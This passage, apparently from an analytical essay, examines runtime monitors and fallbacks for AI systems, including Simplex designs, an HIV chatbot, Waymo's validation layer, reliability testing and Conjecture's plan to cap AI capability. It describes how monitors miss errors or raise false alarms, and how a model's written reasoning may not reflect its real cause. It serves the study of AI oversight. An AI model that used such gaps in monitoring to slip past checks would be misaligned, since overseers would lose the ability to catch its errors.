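Adding the monitor and fallback from the starting example raises accuracy only if the model alone is wrong more than about 1.1% of the time. For a model that is wrong 1% of the time, they lower accuracy from 99% to 98.9%. The shop is still better off with them if a failure in the fallback only means that a customer waits for a clerk. Without them, the model would make 10 unnoticed mistakes in 1,000 requests. With them, only one gets through, and the other failures, nearly 10 of them, happen in the fallback.

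### Failures that the two parts share

The formula uses a single *s* for every request the fallback receives, but the requests the model gets wrong are probably harder for the fallback too. If the fallback still handles 80% of the false alarms correctly but only 50% of the requests the model got wrong, success drops from 97.8% to 96.5%, and the floor drops from 72% to 45%. Testing the fallback on ordinary requests would not reveal its lower success rate on the harder ones.

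In a vehicle, the parts can also fail together for physical reasons. For example, a backup braking system won't help if it relies on the same blinded camera as the main system. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists shared sensors, power, processors, communication, timing and memory as things a safety case has to examine. The safety case must also show that the monitor detects hazards early enough and that the fallback can keep the system safe afterwards.

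Running several copies of the same component doesn't solve this. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that copies remain vulnerable to design faults, which are common in learned components, and that different algorithms or sensors share fewer failures. According to *GURU* (2026), the nuclear industry's main concern about its control software is a fault present in every identical copy, and its established defence is to use different designs.

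### What it costs to stay recoverable

A backup can only save a system that is still in a state the backup can handle. Under its normal controller, the Boeing 777 is therefore supposed to stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller can keep it stable, even if the normal controller could fly safely outside that range. The backup's weakness limits the whole system, so raising the limit would take a better backup rather than a better main controller.

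The original design has another drawback. Once the backup takes over, it stays in control for good, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. If the monitor raises a false alarm on 4% of decisions, the main controller has only a 13% chance of still being in charge after 50 good decisions. Such a system would spend most of its time running on the backup, its weaker controller. Phan and colleagues let the main controller take over again when it is safe, and retrain it on the situations in which it went wrong. They tested this on a rover crossing a field of obstacles and on an artificial pancreas.

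Engineers can also use a more complex and capable backup if checks made while the system runs guarantee safety. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that such checks can replace an advance proof that the backup is safe. They proved that the design as a whole is safe and used it to prevent collisions among simulated F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks that sometimes issued unsafe commands.

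The guarantee can be no stronger than the rule for switching to the backup. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that engineers often can't derive the right threshold, such as how much uncertainty is too much, from a formal specification. They have to find it by testing, and the paper stresses that a threshold found this way is not a formal guarantee. A team can therefore prove that the backup works and that the switch obeys its threshold, but still have chosen the wrong threshold.

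The design is harder still to apply to language models. According to *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026), how to do so is an open question, because these models fail through faulty reasoning and ignored procedures rather than broken hardware or explicit logic errors. Software can calculate how close an aircraft is to stalling, but it has no comparable measure of how close a language model is to making a customer a false promise. A fallback also cannot retract the promise once the customer has read it.

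GURU, a system for engineering and operations, avoids part of the problem because it is used for tasks that already have verified software. Learned agents do the work, and a rules engine determines when to rely on them. The fallback is a validated program, such as one that helps aircraft avoid each other, but few conversations have a comparable fallback.

### Vetted answers about HIV

For a chatbot, the nearest thing to a verified backup may be a set of expert-written answers. *SafeGenChat*, by Aydin, Lakkaraju and colleagues, describes an HIV chatbot with this kind of backup. The chatbot follows the SOFAI design, with the language model Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) as System 1 and a rule-based chatbot as System 2. The rule-based chatbot uses 47 questions and answers published by UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV and AIDS.

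The controller is a short series of rules:

1. If the estimated risk of the question is above 0.8, the question goes straight to the rule-based chatbot.
2. Until the rule-based chatbot has answered 15 questions, it handles everything.
3. After that, the controller considers the model's answer if the model's confidence, its record and the risk together pass a threshold.
4. If a vetted answer is available for comparison, the controller accepts the model's answer only if the two texts are similar enough.

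Each of these rules has a weak point. Software estimates risk by looking for keywords, so "medication" counts as high risk and "die" as unacceptable. The harmless question "Did many people die of AIDS in the 1980s?" would therefore go to the rule-based chatbot, while "Can I stop my pills now that I feel fine?" would get the default rating unless "pills" was on the list. At the last step, two texts can be very similar but contradict each other, for example if one describes something as safe and the other as not safe. If there is no vetted answer for comparison, the controller treats the model's answer as correct, although mistakes are hardest to catch in those cases.

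The rules limit how many questions this system can answer. If 20% of questions go straight to the rule-based chatbot, and its answers cover 70% of those, the system can answer at most 94% of all questions, however good the model becomes. An operator may well want this limit, because declining to answer can be the right result for a dangerous question that the vetted answers don't cover.

Aydin and colleagues haven't yet tested the chatbot with users or compared it with the model alone. They did test a possible replacement for the keywords, a language model called Granite Guardian that detects harmful content. It flagged 3 of the 47 vetted question-and-answer pairs as harmful, though all 47 were presumably safe. In the formula, that is a false alarm rate of about 6%. The test included no dangerous exchanges, so it can't measure how many the classifier would catch. The researchers concluded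 that using the classifier without adaptation may not be viable.

### Cars

Waymo has by far the most experience in real use. It explained its design in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025). According to *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025), the company was trying to build trust after its cars were involved in several deadly incidents with pets.

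The fast part of Waymo's driving system is a neural network that combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with lasers. The slow part is a vision-language model trained with the help of Google's Gemini. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, the fast part detects room to pass, but the slow part can signal that the car should turn around or take another route. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that vision-language models are too slow and have too little spatial awareness to control a car alone.

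Both parts feed into another network, which proposes the car's path, so neither is a fallback for the other and no controller chooses between them. Neither part contains hand-written rules. A separate validation layer on board applies rules afterwards, checking every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and blocking any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo calls this layer "AI-based", so it isn't purely a set of rules.

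Whether the layer caps performance depends on which limits it enforces. A limit that follows from physics, such as the distance a car needs to stop, blocks only paths that were bad anyway, but a traffic law can also block a good one. To get past the burning vehicle, a car might have to cross a solid line, and a check that never allowed this would leave it stuck.

Waymo reports more than 170 million miles without a human driver up to December 2025. Compared with an average human driver over the same distance in the same cities, its cars had between 82% and 92% fewer crashes in each of three categories: crashes that set off an airbag, caused any injury, or caused a serious injury. These figures describe the whole system, including its sensors, maps and training, so they don't show how many crashes the validation layer prevented or how much rules contributed.

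Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, argues that the layer is essential. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), he says the company tried pure end-to-end systems, in which one network turns sensor data directly into steering commands, and found that they couldn't meet its safety standard at its scale of operation. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are relying on such systems. Axios points out that the standards Waymo promotes also favour Waymo because of its head start, and that the debate isn't settled. Waymo's experience makes the claim worth taking seriously, but the company hasn't published the comparison behind it.

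Nvidia's system in Mercedes cars is closer to Simplex, because it runs a learned driving system beside a classical one. The formula applies to it more directly than to Waymo's design, but a crash rate for the whole car would be just as hard to interpret. A low rate could mean that the learned system rarely errs, or that it errs often and the classical one takes over.

Either company could separate these effects by replaying the same simulated drives with the safety component on and off. The drives that crash only when it is off would show how many errors it catches, and those in which it intervenes although the original path was safe would give its false alarm rate. Waymo already simulates billions of miles, so it could run this test without putting anyone at risk.

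## Control, insight and capability: what is traded for what

Operators usually want rules to reduce mistakes, but also to give them control (the system follows their orders) and insight (they can find out afterwards why it did something). People often assume that control and insight make the system less capable, which is easier to judge when all three are measured separately.

### Three measures

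*Controllability* means that an operator can make the system do or not do a specified thing. To measure it, the operator can write orders, such as "send a survey after every conversation" and "never refund $1,000 or more", run cases that make each order hard to follow, and count how often the system complies. The lowest score on any order matters more than the average, because perfect compliance on surveys doesn't make up for 90% on refunds.

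*Observability* means that an operator can tell from the system's records what it did and why. To test whether the records show what the system did, someone reads them for a random sample of cases and says what happened, and the operator checks these answers against the actual outcomes. To test whether they show why, the reader predicts what the system would have done if one fact had been different, for example if the order had been 31 days old instead of 29, and the operator reruns the case with that change. The score is the share of answers that are correct.

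*Capability* is the share of wanted tasks that the system does correctly. If the operator wants every request handled, capability equals yield. Passing an impossible request to a clerk counts toward reliability but not toward capability.

Engineers use the first two words differently. In control theory, a system is controllable if suitable inputs can bring it from any state to any other in a finite time. It is observable if its internal state can be worked out from its inputs and outputs over some period. A shop needs its refund system to follow certain orders, but doesn't need to be able to bring it into every possible state. The difference matters even more for observability, because someone who runs an open-weight model can read every number inside it, which is more than the engineers' definition requires, and still have no idea why it refused a refund.

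### The five couplings compared

The table compares each coupling with a baseline in which the same model acts alone, has the same tools and is given the rules only in its prompt. The entries are judgements based on the experiments and deployments, not measurements.

| Coupling | Controllability | Observability | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | Higher: the model can do only what the list contains, though it still chooses among the commands | Slightly higher: the log holds each exact command, but no reason for it | Lower with a short list, because missing commands cap it; about the same if the model can write programs |
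| Checks | High for prohibitions, because every proposal has to pass; low for orders to act, because a refusal produces nothing | Higher for refusals, which come with a broken rule; unchanged for accepted proposals | Lower if the check refuses right results; higher if retries succeed |
| Rule-made decisions | High: changing one rule changes every later decision | High once the facts are in, because anyone can rerun the rules; low for the reading of the text | Higher on long protocols; far lower where the facts don't settle the answer |
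| Fixed scripts | High for required steps and their order; low for what the model writes within a step | Higher: the record gives the step at which a case went wrong | Higher where order matters or tools fail; lower for requests the author didn't foresee |
| Fallbacks | Depends on the monitor, because errors it misses go through | Slightly higher: the record gives the reason for each switch, but not for the model's error | Higher if the fallback does better on the cases it receives; lower if false alarms are common |

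Rules are generally much better at preventing an action than at making one happen. Scripts are a partial exception because ordinary software can carry out a required step by itself, as Salesforce's survey trigger does.

Having rules determine the whole decision gives the operator the most control and insight, because the operator can read and change every rule. It also has the widest range of effects on capability, because the model's knowledge cannot make up for what the rules leave out.

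### Insight that costs nothing, and insight that misleads

Control, insight and capability don't always trade off against each other. In the St. Gallen experiment, the hybrid handled long intake protocols far more accurately than the model alone, and anyone can replay its decisions from the recorded answers.

A readable record can also mislead. Suppose a customer writes on 20 April that she bought her boots on "3/4", meaning 3 April, and the model reads this as 4 March. The rules then produce the following trace:

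- purchase date: 4 March
- today's date: 20 April
- days since purchase: 47
- limit: 30 days
- decision: refuse the exchange

The arithmetic and the logic are right, but the customer bought the boots 17 days ago and is entitled to the exchange. A supervisor who reads only the trace will find no error. If a model misreads 1% of facts independently and each decision uses ten, nearly 10% of decisions rest on at least one false fact, even though their traces look flawless. Keeping the customer's words beside each fact helps, because the supervisor can then see "3/4" and question how the model read it.

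More control can even reduce insight. If software blocks every answer except "yes" and "no", a model that would have written "yes, but only on weekdays" writes only "yes", and the operator doesn't see the condition. Letting the model reason freely first and storing that text may preserve some of this information, though a model's written reasoning isn't guaranteed to be the real cause of its answer.

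### How many trials it takes

Showing that a system almost always does the right thing is harder than showing that it usually does. A reliability of 99.9% means 1,000 failures in a million requests, while 99.999% means 10. Telling these two levels apart takes a great deal of testing, even if the system passes every test.

As with the tests of drafted rules, a system with a failure rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of completing *n* independent trials without a failure. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 trials without a failure, an operator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%.

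| Reliability to demonstrate | Trials needed, with no failures | Time at 1,000 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 299 | 7 hours |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 3 days |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 30 days |
| 99.999% | 299,572 | 300 days |

Someone also has to establish that each of those results was right. At a minute per result, checking 300,000 of them takes 5,000 hours.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the operator needs some 474,000 trials in total. A system with a true failure rate of one in 100,000 has only a 5% chance of getting through 300,000 requests without a failure. To have a good chance of passing, a system has to be much better than the target. One that fails once in a million requests would pass about 74% of the time.

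The trials also have to be independent and come from the real mix of requests. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict their statistical method to tasks that each start in a fresh session. If an agent carries its memory from one task to the next, one early mistake can spoil many later tasks, so 300,000 tasks are not 300,000 independent trials. The count should also restart when the model is updated, and few models stay unchanged for 300 days.

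### Checking every case instead of a sample

If a rule has a finite number of cases, it is better to check them all than to test a sample. The invented law on spacecraft crews depends on four yes-or-no facts, so there are only 16 combinations. A lawyer can write down the right answer for each, and software can compare these answers with the rule's output. If all 16 match, there is no failure rate left to estimate, and it doesn't matter how common each case is in practice.

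Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of combinations. A computer can check all of the roughly one billion combinations of thirty facts, but not the roughly 8 × 10²⁸ combinations of ninety-six. A solver can often avoid checking them one by one by reasoning about whole groups of cases at once. To show that a rule never permits a refund of $1,000 or more, the solver looks for a request of at least that amount that the rule permits. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every possible request.

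Such a proof covers what the rules do with the facts they receive, not whether those facts are true. The limit on refunds holds whatever the model writes, so an operator can rely on it without running 300,000 trials, provided that every payment goes through the check and the software works as intended. But whether the right customer gets the right amount depends on the model's reading, so showing that this happens 99.999% of the time takes as many trials for a hybrid as for a model alone.

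A reliability floor is therefore much easier to demonstrate than overall reliability. I expect many disagreements over "guaranteed" AI systems to arise when a seller has demonstrated only the floor and the buyer assumes the seller has demonstrated overall reliability too.

### Finding rare failures faster

The part that does need trials may need fewer than plain sampling requires. Plain sampling takes even more trials to estimate a failure rate than to bound it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about 10 million trials. They tried to reduce this number by using the fact that models tend to fail on the same few inputs.

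One study turned school maths problems into templates with gaps for names and numbers, and generated about 100,000 versions of each. Three small models answered every problem several times, and each model's most common answer was counted. This removed most random slips and left the persistent errors, which were concentrated on particular numbers. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. On another template, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures involved an area of 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

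Their method makes use of this pattern:

1. Draw problems at random and see which ones the model gets wrong.
2. Make the names and numbers from those problems more likely in the next draw.
3. Repeat for ten rounds, so that the sample contains more and more failures.
4. Estimate the true failure rate from the biased sample by giving less weight to problems that it over-represents.

For example, if 2/7 appears in 10% of all problems but half of the sample, each failure on a problem with 2/7 counts as a fifth of a failure.

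For Gemini on one template, this reached the same precision as plain sampling with 156 times fewer trials. For every other combination of model and template, the reduction was at most about 17-fold, often only two- to fivefold, and in a few settings zero. The estimates were still precise enough to distinguish models that look the same on an ordinary test. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B 0.061%.

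Where a model never failed in a million trials, Kim and colleagues give an upper bound of 0.00053% on its failure rate, at 99% confidence. To save computing time, they generated between 16 and 40 answers to each problem and drew repeatedly from those answers for the trials. An error missing from those answers could never turn up, so I'd treat the bound as optimistic.

One advantage of the method for hybrid systems is that it identifies the inputs where a rule would help most. A developer who learns that a model can't multiply 35 by 43 can have code do the multiplication. But the method needs inputs with a known structure and known right answers, and nobody has a list of all the gaps in a customer's message. It also works less well when the system uses a single answer from the model, as many products do.

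### A cap on purpose

Failures are easier to anticipate if developers know what a system can do. Some researchers therefore want to cap what systems can do. The London company Conjecture, which Connor Leahy co-founded in 2022, made this its main line of research. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposed building systems that reason as people do, so that developers could predict their abilities and keep them at roughly a human level.

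AI developers usually gain new capabilities by training larger models, without knowing beforehand what those models will be able to do. People were still discovering uses for GPT-3 long after its release. A developer may therefore not notice when a model goes from harmless to dangerous. People have long experience of what human-level reasoning can do, and existing laws and institutions are designed around it, though it is not safe in itself.

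Conjecture uses "Magic" for any computation that works without anyone understanding how. Developers would use as little of it as possible and keep track of where it is. The model for this is the programming language Rust, in which programmers have to use the word "unsafe" to mark code that escapes the language's memory checks.

The company deliberately withheld most of the technical details. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) gives an outline: train language models for specific, predictable tasks, use them sparingly, and combine them with ordinary software into a library of human-level routines, with a person involved throughout. The fullest account came from Leahy and Alfour (2024), in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, which sets out five phases:

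1. A platform on which developers can write and run "tactics", small programs that call a language model at chosen points.
2. A programming language for tactics, called CTAC. It borrows ideas from a language for writing proofs in which a single keyword can undo a failed step.
3. Large libraries of tactics that people can still read and test.
4. A training method that adds knowledge to a model piece by piece and checks what the model makes of each piece. Ideally the model would start out knowing patterns but no facts, which the company couldn't afford to build.
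5. Programs that reproduce human reasoning on whole tasks.

Leahy told readers of the roadmap that nobody has a theory of which problems need a neural network and which need only code. Until someone has one, the practical answer is to use as much code as possible and put tight bounds on the rest.

The third phase shows how hard it is to bound what a system can learn to do. Leahy and Alfour's example is Voyager, in which GPT-4 played Minecraft only by writing short programs that later programs could reuse. People can read every program, so observability is high. But Leahy and Alfour concede that a similar system with a keyboard and mouse would by default have no bound on what it might learn to do. This is again the exception to the argument about rules, since the rules don't cap a model that can write general programs. The bound would have to come from people reviewing each program, and Voyager's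 library soon filled with clumsy ones such as "mineFiveCoalOresV2".

Writing a system as code doesn't by itself make it predictable. The roadmap retells a former employee's account of Oracle's database software, whose millions of lines depend on thousands of interacting settings. Nobody understands all of it, so every change means running millions of tests, which takes days. Leahy and Alfour use the story to show that AI is worse still, because a neural network has no separate parts to test.

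### Whether a capped system can compete

One commenter on the forum version of *Cognitive Emulation* wrote that it lacked the detail needed to judge the plan and left most of the decisive questions open. Another objection, in a longer published reply, was that it was unclear why a system held at human level should be any safer than a black box. According to the same reply, a secret, locked-down system would look the same to outsiders as any other black box. Leahy had said in an interview that making the human-level system superhuman would probably just be a matter of changing some variables, and that this would be fatal. If he is right, the limit protects people only while whoever controls the system leaves it in place. Conjecture accepted part of this criticism from the start, saying that the design was no defence against malicious or careless users.

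A more damaging objection is that bounded systems will lose to less bounded ones. Conjecture called its route slower, and conceded in a footnote that the chess computer Deep Blue, which took a lot of hand-crafted work, was far weaker than AlphaZero, which learned the game. Sutton makes a very similar argument in *The Bitter Lesson*. One reader thought the project would have needed to start years earlier to catch up. Another replied that a rival effort to sequence the human genome started nearly seven years after the first and finished at about the same time. The comparison doesn't help much, because the later effort had a faster method and Conjecture expected its own to be slower.

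Conjecture replied that the lower power was intentional, because it believed there was no safe way to scale autonomous black boxes to superintelligence. This is consistent, but it means the plan works only if others also accept a cap on power. Leahy agreed, and called the choice between understandable and more powerful systems a political one. A reader of the roadmap objected to leaving that choice to governments, because the incentives to choose power are strong and it would be hard to say exactly where an understandable system ends.

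The objection applies fully to a company trying to change how the whole industry builds AI, but less to a single business. A bank that uses rules to approve loans, for example, can accept a less capable system if the extra control is worth more to it than the customers it loses.

*2 Years* (Leahy, 2024) described Conjecture as a company of 20 people fully committed to the approach. Conjecture released the platform and an early version of CTAC, but the last two phases remained research. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down, and became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for governments to prevent the development of superintelligent AI. Small companies close for many reasons, so the closure doesn't show that the idea was wrong. But neither the 2023 proposal nor the roadmap reports a test of its main claim, that a system built from bounded parts has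 predictable abilities as a whole. A fairly simple test would be for the developers to write down what a library of tactics can and can't do, then pay outsiders to try to prove them wrong.
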